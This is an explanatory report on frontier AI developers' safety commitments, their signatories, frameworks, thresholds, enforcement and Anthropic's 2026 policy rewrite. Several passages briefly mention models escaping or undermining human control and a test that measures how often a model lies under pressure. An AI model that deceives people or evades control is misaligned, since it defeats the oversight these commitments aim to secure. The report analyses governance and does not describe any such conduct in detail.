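# Frontier AI developers' shared safety commitments: what they require, who has joined, and whether they can be enforced or insured against

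## What counts as a safety commitment and when a commitment becomes a standard

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. They concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, automating a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Companies say in them how they will test for such dangers, what protections they will add and when they will hold a model back. The first commitments date from 2023. Seven companies made joint promises to the White House that year, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own policy. Sixteen companies made another joint pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California and other states have since written parts of these promises into law, and six companies signed a further voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

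People often call these commitments "standards". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the 2026 accord as a path toward a self-regulation standard. That description is fair as long as "toward" is taken to mean that the accord is not yet a standard. A commitment can be far from a standard in the strict sense, and further still from being enforceable.

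### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability then available. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, apply the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models whose results on a broad set of general benchmarks are no more than a year behind the best. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was a frontier model at launch but no longer is.

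California's legislators instead defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This test and the capability test can give different results, because an older model still exceeds the threshold after newer models surpass it, and a new model trained very efficiently could reach the frontier without exceeding the threshold. The Act requires a state department to review the definition every year, starting by January 2027.

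A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute required a company to make. In July 2023, for example, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release (American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Because "voluntary" describes only how the promise came about, a court or regulator may still be able to hold the company to it.

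A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The core of a framework is usually a rule that if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place. The philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky called this an "if-then commitment". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts his argument that people who disagree about how soon catastrophic risks will arrive can still agree on such a rule.

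A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice with a basic technical background who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold also calls for safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

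An external assessor is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. They also distinguish evaluation, which measures something, such as how well a model answers questions about virology, from verification, which establishes whether a particular claim is true, such as whether the company ran the tests it described. An assessor that checks a company against fixed criteria is an auditor, and standards provide those criteria.

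### Policy, pledge, standard, duty

Four kinds of rule turn up in this field, and it helps to ask of each who writes it and who can change it.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | One company | That company, alone | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Shared pledge | Several companies, often with a government as host | The signatories together, though any one of them can walk away | The Seoul commitments |
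| Technical standard | A committee at a standards body | The body, through its own procedure | The ISO standard for paper sizes |
| Legal duty | A legislature or regulator | The same legislature or regulator | California's SB 53 |

Company policies change easily. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable, because the science moves quickly and a fixed policy would soon be a bad one. But anyone who relies on a company policy is relying on its current version. The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain changes publicly.

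A technical standard is a specification precise enough for different people to apply it and get the same answer. For example, an A4 sheet measures 210 by 297 millimetres, which a buyer can check with a ruler. Few frontier safety commitments are that precise. In 2023 the seven companies promised to work with standards-setting bodies on a technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated audio and video from human-made content, but this committed them only to helping write a standard. Standards are also voluntary by default, and become binding when a contract, a purchasing rule or a statute refers to them.

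California's SB 53 is an example of a legal duty. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer that does not comply can face a civil penalty, enforced by the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

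Such a duty can exist without a technical standard. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans. The enacted text lists ten topics a framework must address, including how the company sets its thresholds and uses third parties, but leaves most of the substance to the company. The law can therefore hold a developer to what it wrote, but it requires less of a developer that wrote little.

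### The steps from one to the next

A single company's policy usually becomes a general rule in four steps: common wording, common practice, an agreed way to check compliance, and adoption by a standards body or in law. A practice is an early standard when several companies have promised or adopted it but no standards body or law has yet done so. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that early norms on access, evaluation and disclosure, which they call "soft law", shape what formal oversight can later require.

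Agreeing on common wording is the easiest step toward a standard. By December 2025, twenty companies had accepted the Seoul text (sixteen originally and four later), but only twelve companies had published frameworks, and the contents varied. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks included some deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, nine had capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. This suggests that publishing a framework was becoming common practice at the end of 2025, but promising to halt development under stated conditions was less common. The count predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

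The third step is the hard one. Compare three thresholds for roughly the same danger, all from METR's collection:

- Anthropic's, in the 2025 version of its policy, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy such weapons.
- OpenAI's is meaningful assistance to a novice, relative to the tools available in 2021.
- Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor with a known threat, or to a PhD-level expert with a novel one.

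These three wordings are similar, but they differ in their baselines (OpenAI's is fixed in 2021, and the other two name no year) and in whom the model is supposed to help. The same model could therefore cross one threshold but not another. The wordings also give no number for "significantly" or "meaningful". Until developers agree on a shared test, an outsider can check whether a company followed its own procedure but will struggle to compare two companies.

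Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade an audit by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The 2026 White House accord gives external auditors a role but, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, sets no single testing method. Its signatories are to meet and work out standards among themselves.

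Lawmakers can adopt a practice without waiting for the third step. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators called the publication of frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. They added that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and made the practice compulsory. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can evaluate and enforce. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so practices that companies agree on later can also become part of the legal duty.

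### Why rivals sign, and why they defect

The obvious reason for developers to sign a safety commitment is to improve their reputation. After the 2026 accord, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the laboratories' technology, in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A developer that already pays for careful testing also benefits from a shared pledge if its competitors then have to pay for testing too.

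A company may also make a pledge to influence legislation. If a legislature copies the pledge, companies that helped write it have a head start, and the accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Developers also try to shape statutes directly. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. A pledge might equally be meant to prevent legislation by giving lawmakers a reason to wait. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, and one company may well have both.

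Developers have a reason to break a shared pledge because keeping it causes delays and takes staff time. In a toy example with invented numbers, five developers sign a pledge. Each one that keeps it loses 10 from the delay and staff time, but produces a benefit of 3 for each of the five through fewer accidents and calmer customers. If all five comply, each ends up with 5 × 3 − 10 = 5. If one quietly stops, it gets 4 × 3 = 12. If everyone stops, everyone gets 0. Stopping saves a developer 10 and loses it 3, so it gains 7 whatever the others do. The pledge therefore collapses, even though all five would prefer that everyone kept it.

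Now suppose that outsiders detect a breach with probability *p*, and that a developer who is caught loses *L* through fines, lost contracts or embarrassment. The developer does better by complying when *p* × *L* is greater than 7. If *L* is 20, outsiders would have to catch more than 35% of breaches. The example leaves out a good deal, notably that real companies interact year after year and can respond to defection by defecting themselves, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single round.

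This kind of pressure does seem to operate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) claims more generally that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow, though companies sometimes resist such incentives. Developers can also defect without openly withdrawing. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued that because pausing is so expensive, developers have strong reasons to comply superficially, which is easier than leaving and much harder to detect.

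Brundage and colleagues see a way to reverse the financial incentive against compliance. If customers can recognise a developer that has passed a rigorous audit, that developer wins contracts and compliance begins to pay for itself. Without that recognition, a careful developer bears higher costs than a careless one that makes similar claims.

### Four questions, and one promise written twice

The toy example also suggests what to ask about any commitment.

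- Who joined? Attendance doesn't count. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were at the White House meeting in September 2026 and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.
- What must be done? The answer lies in the verbs, the dates and the qualifiers.
- Who checks? It may be the company, an assessor that the company picks and pays, or a public authority.
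- What follows a breach? Possibly nothing. Possibly bad press, a lost contract, dearer insurance or a fine. A court might also treat a widely kept promise as evidence of the standard of care, meaning the conduct it expects of a reasonable company.

An invented promise could be written in two ways. The first is "Developers should seek appropriate external testing of their most capable models." The second is "Each signatory will, by 30 June 2027, have an external assessor test whether each frontier model it offers to the public can provide help with biological weapons, and will publish the assessor's summary."

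| Question | "Should" | "Will, by 30 June 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined? | Unclear, since "developers" names nobody | Every company on the list of signatories |
| What must be done? | Seek whatever testing the company finds appropriate | One kind of test, on a defined class of models, by a date, with a published result |
| Who checks? | Nobody | Anyone can look for the summary on 1 July; few can judge how good the testing was |
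| What follows a breach? | Nothing, and a breach is hard even to identify | Public embarrassment, but still no penalty |

Most of the improvement comes from the date, the named test and the published summary, and less from changing "should" to "will". "Each signatory will seek appropriate testing" would be nearly as vague as the original. In the Seoul text, for example, signatories say they "will" do many things, often "as appropriate". But they also undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and an outsider can check that by looking for the documents. Even the second version doesn't specify how much access the assessor gets or what the company does if the result is bad.

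The signatories of the White House accord took a similar step on 3 December 2026, when they met administration officials and set dates for parts of the accord. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They made a weaker commitment on the board committees that will review compliance, which they "will aim to" have meet by 31 January 2027. A company that misses the auditor deadline has clearly broken its commitment, but one that misses the committee date can still claim to have tried.

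## The first shared pledges: the White House in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House commitments, a three-page text with no deadlines, and promised to start on them immediately. According to a White House fact sheet, eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Some of the later signatories build few large models themselves, but all sixteen made essentially the same promises.

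### The eight White House commitments

The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In it the companies made eight commitments:

1. They will "red-team" their models, meaning that their own staff and outside experts will try to make a model do harmful things. The testers must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself, and bias.
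2. They will work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company will set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, which can also handle this exchange.
3. They will protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Companies will therefore restrict access to staff who need it for their jobs and run a programme to detect insider threats.
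4. They will reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. They will develop ways for people to tell that sound or images came from AI, such as watermarks. Text is outside this commitment, and so are the default voices of AI assistants.
6. They will publish a report on each significant new model they release, covering its capabilities, its limits, the safety tests and its effects on fairness. They may hold back findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.
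7. They will prioritise research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and protecting children.
8. They will build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education so that people can benefit from it.

Some of these commitments are much easier to break than others. A company that gave every employee access to its model weights would plainly breach the third, but it is hard to imagine what would breach the eighth.

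The biggest omission from the 2023 White House commitments is a rule about what a company must do when test results are bad. The text opens with the principle that companies have a duty to make their products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to hold a model back. A developer could find that its model helps novices make a nerve agent, report this in general terms and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of them.

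### Which models, and for how long

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only certain new ones, and the two rounds of signatories agreed to different scope clauses. In July the companies limited their promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 listed as examples of that frontier. Within days, CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank in Washington, pointed out that this excluded every new system that only matched GPT-4.

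In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* made each signatory's own best model the benchmark, covering models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company". This scope is wider than July's, because no company's best model can be ahead of the industry's best. The September clause would have covered a new Cohere model that was the company's strongest yet but weaker than GPT-4, while the July clause would have excluded such a model from Inflection. The later signatories, most of them further from the frontier, therefore took on the broader obligation.

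Both clauses compare models "overall", so a specialised model that was better than any other at designing pathogens but mediocre at everything else would fall outside both. The clauses also don't specify whether "current" means 2023 or the day of each release. If it means 2023, nearly every serious model released today is in scope, but if it means the day of release, only models that surpass all existing models overall are.

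The White House loosened the September text in other ways too. Companies now had to test for each listed danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test and share information in ways consistent with their contracts. Both changes are reasonable for a firm like Salesforce, though a company could cite its own contracts as a reason to share less.

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations. California's SB 53 now covers some of these issues for the largest developers, and a signatory might argue that this releases it from the overlapping promises. Someone else might reply that only a federal rule would release it, and nobody has the authority to settle the disagreement.

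### Scoring the signatories

The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the companies' commitments in place, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports the first comprehensive check of whether the companies had kept those commitments.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 smaller promises, using the original wording, and gave a company one point for each promise that its published documents showed it had kept. For sixteen companies, this required 480 judgements. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press investigations could not affect a score.

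The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the earlier group's two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. They suspect the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the promises better.

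Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each earned two of three possible points. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure can be right, because five companies with at most two points each cannot reach 22.9% of the 48 points available.

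The highest average score, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, though half the companies made no such models and mostly got their points for that reason. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming across all the listed dangers, and only they could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, even though such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

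A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published proof, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has a good reason to keep the details private. Still, each of the three points for weight security went to at least one company, so those that published nothing could probably disclose something without helping anyone steal the weights.

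Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Public documents also cannot show whether a company acted because it had signed, so a firm that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 gets the same point as one that started in response to the pledge. The 53.3% is therefore a better measure of what the companies have shown publicly than of how well they behaved.

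Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the pledge's design, because the White House created no way to monitor the promises or report progress to the public. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would prove completion, fit each company's business and come with regular public reports.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), begins by briefly restating the eight White House promises as "current best practices". The new material covers what a company does when a model turns out to be too dangerous, a question the White House text had left open.

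The signatories organised their promises under three outcomes. The first, which takes up five of the eight numbered paragraphs, is that they identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Each company will assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It will set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model is to them. It will explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. It will also keep investing in its ability to do all this.

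The second outcome is accountability within the company, which will assign roles and resources to the work. The third is transparency. Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justifies. They should still give trusted actors, such as their home governments, the information they withhold from the public.

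The strongest sentence in the text is the promise to stop. If a company cannot bring the risks of a model below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". There is no exception for a company whose competitors carry on. (The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety grades from a campaigning non-profit, reports that four leading developers have since weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause unilaterally.)

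In practice, the company makes every decision on which the promise depends. It sets the threshold for intolerable risk, tests the model, chooses the protections, and estimates how much risk remains. It then continues only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. A developer that sets its threshold very high can therefore keep the promise without ever having to stop.

The signatories accepted some limits on this freedom. They said that thresholds should come with an explanation and specific examples of intolerable situations, and that trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", should have input. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, but they didn't assign that assessment to anyone outside the company. The last paragraph of the commitments requires them only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take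 part, so a company could comply by reporting that none do.

The text sets no penalty for a breach. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, likewise described the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation. Both comments appear in the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

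### Who signed in Seoul

Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the other seven, only Elon Musk's xAI is American. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* gives the home countries of the rest as France for Mistral AI, South Korea for Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates for G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, and China for Zhipu.

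Four more companies joined in February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty companies, three of them Chinese.

No purely American pledge could have included a group this wide, but two of China's best-known developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not in it. Neither is Apple, the last company to join the White House commitments.

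### Who has published a framework

The signatories had promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. An early-2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists eleven, including one from xAI that was still marked as a draft. By December 2025 Nvidia had made it twelve. METR then sorted the twenty signatories as follows:

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
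|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had not published the framework they had promised. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published one, compared with two of the seven from China, the Gulf and South Korea. None of the three Chinese companies had published one.

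Little had changed by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. It also found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, neither of which had promised one in Seoul. It did not grade 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, and any of those four could have published one since December 2025. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore that at least twelve of the twenty signatories have a framework, and that Zhipu and probably Mistral still do not.

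Having a framework is also an easy standard to meet. The institute's seven reviewers gave xAI's framework a D and criticized it for having no procedure that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. Zhipu had no framework and got a D-, only one step lower. The reviewers gave it credit mainly for the effect of Chinese regulation.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks shows how far the Seoul text had shaped them by December 2025. All twelve included deployment safeguards, accountability measures and a way of updating the framework. All but Naver's described security for model weights. This contrasts with the low scores that Wang and colleagues gave for weight security a year earlier, although developers can publish a plan to secure the weights more easily than evidence that they are secure.

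Agreement was weaker on the promise to halt development or deployment. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI covered only deployment, Magic and Nvidia covered only development, and Cohere covered neither. Only six frameworks had capability thresholds and conditions for both kinds of halt: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a strict reading of the Seoul commitments, only six of the twenty signatories had put the central promise fully into writing.

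That reading may be too strict. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place. Its phrase "not to develop or deploy" could also mean that a company need only stop one of the two. On this looser reading, eleven of the twelve published frameworks pass.

The frameworks also overlap in the dangers they cover. Most include AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Half also include the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. Google DeepMind adds large-scale manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Cohere instead lists malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and hardly addresses catastrophic risks.

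### Why nobody can compare the thresholds

At the time of the Seoul summit Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI in China, asked for thresholds that were "interoperable", so that they would protect others and not only those who set them. The thresholds that followed were not interoperable. Those for automating AI research have even less in common than the biological ones:

| Developer | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
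|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Anthropic's own junior staff |
| OpenAI ("High") | Have the impact of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind (automation level 1) | Fully automate the work of any team improving AI capabilities, at similar cost | Google's research teams |
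| Microsoft ("High") | Complete general tasks worth several days of human labour, or most coding tasks | Generalist workers or expert programmers |
| Amazon | Replace human researchers and automate the whole development of dangerous frontier models | Human researchers in general |

A model would probably cross Anthropic's threshold well before Google DeepMind's, since replacing one junior researcher is easier than replacing any team. Outsiders can't compare the thresholds much further, because three of the five measure a model against the company's own employees, and only the company knows how good they are. These thresholds are from December 2025, and some companies have rewritten theirs since.

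A threshold can also move without anyone rewriting it. Amazon measures a model's help with weapons against "other publicly available research or tools", whereas OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. Suppose a rival's public chatbot can already guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and Amazon and OpenAI each develop a model that is just as helpful. OpenAI's model would cross its threshold because no tool in 2021 could do this, but Amazon's arguably would not, because it adds nothing to what the public already has. Under a rule like Amazon's, the first company to release a dangerous capability therefore makes it easier for others to release it too.

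xAI set numerical thresholds. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with the questions could check this, but the test measures how often the model refuses, not how much it knows, so a user who got around the refusals could still get the information. For loss of control, xAI used a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The company required only a dishonesty rate below 50%.

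Developers differed just as widely on cyberattacks. Magic would treat a model as dangerous if it cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. Meta asked whether a model could break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish for much less than criminals charge for the service. Anthropic had no cyber threshold at that point and said the danger needed further investigation.

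Even identical thresholds would give different results if some companies tested their models less thoroughly than others. A tester who asks a model a few simple questions will find less than one who gives the model tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Drawing out a model's full capabilities in this way is called elicitation, and only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to it. Without elicitation, a company can find that its model is below its threshold partly because the tests missed some of what the model can do.

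The companies agreed in Seoul to define "intolerable" risk, but METR (2025) observed that there was no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk. Civil aviation and nuclear power have had decades of accidents and near misses to help them work this out. AI developers have had to set their thresholds with very little data, so it isn't surprising that the thresholds differ.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the weakness, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same twelve companies' documents, found commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Most companies could therefore have improved a great deal by copying their competitors' published practices.

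## How companies rewrote and applied their own frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed its central promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original (Anthropic, 2026), so the change could spread too. Later in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training and held models back, which gives some evidence of how far the frameworks guide what companies do.

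### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level was a package of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights, and more capable models needed higher levels. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before its models reached the matching capabilities, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

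The policy had its first serious use in May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. No pause was necessary because the protections were ready. They included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop them.

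The same release also showed how easily a company can drop a promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its current policy didn't do so. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs.

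Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy on its website, but the main list of revisions didn't include it, so someone relying on the 2023 promise would have had to compare documents to find out that it was gone.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of measures. The first contains plans the company expects to achieve whatever its rivals do. The second contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone.

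The threshold for automated AI research shows the difference. The industry list asks a developer for a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a major state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own list consists of work to be done:

- ambitious research projects on security
- complete logs of important AI development, which AI systems search for threats and suspicious behaviour
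- systematic checks of how its models behave
- internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than its paid outside testers do
- public risk reports, with external review

Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument. It would then have followed its plan, which would not require it to stop.

In 2023, Anthropic's framework called for a pause if a model was dangerous and its safeguards were not ready. After the rewrite, the decision to pause also depends on competitors. Anthropic adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", meant to keep it in line with the industry list when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The news outlet Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

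Anthropic also changed how it judges risk. Its old policy aimed to keep risk below an acceptable level. In its new risk reports, due every three to six months, it explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public targets rather than "hard commitments".

Targets of this kind can still produce results. One of Anthropic's goals was to build an internal method that could find weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

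Later revisions gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust can request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, AI writer Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale.

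### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but it can't make a strong case when it is unsure whether a threshold has been crossed. American policy had also moved toward competitiveness and growth.

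The higher safety levels were a separate problem because they might require protections that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

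Anthropic's most general argument is that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

This is a serious argument, and Anthropic did keep the part of the old policy that it had shown it could manage alone, promising protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever others do. But any leading developer can make the same argument, and each one that acts on it gives the others more reason to do the same. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise to pause before keeping that promise had put it behind any competitor.

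The Next Web, a technology news site, called Anthropic's position a paradox. Within six months, the company had warned of a "serious civilisational challenge" from AI, weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public and then released it. Mowshowitz objects to the business plan. As he reads the prospectus, Anthropic intends to use AI to build better AI and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, the company is pursuing a capability that its own policy treats as dangerous.

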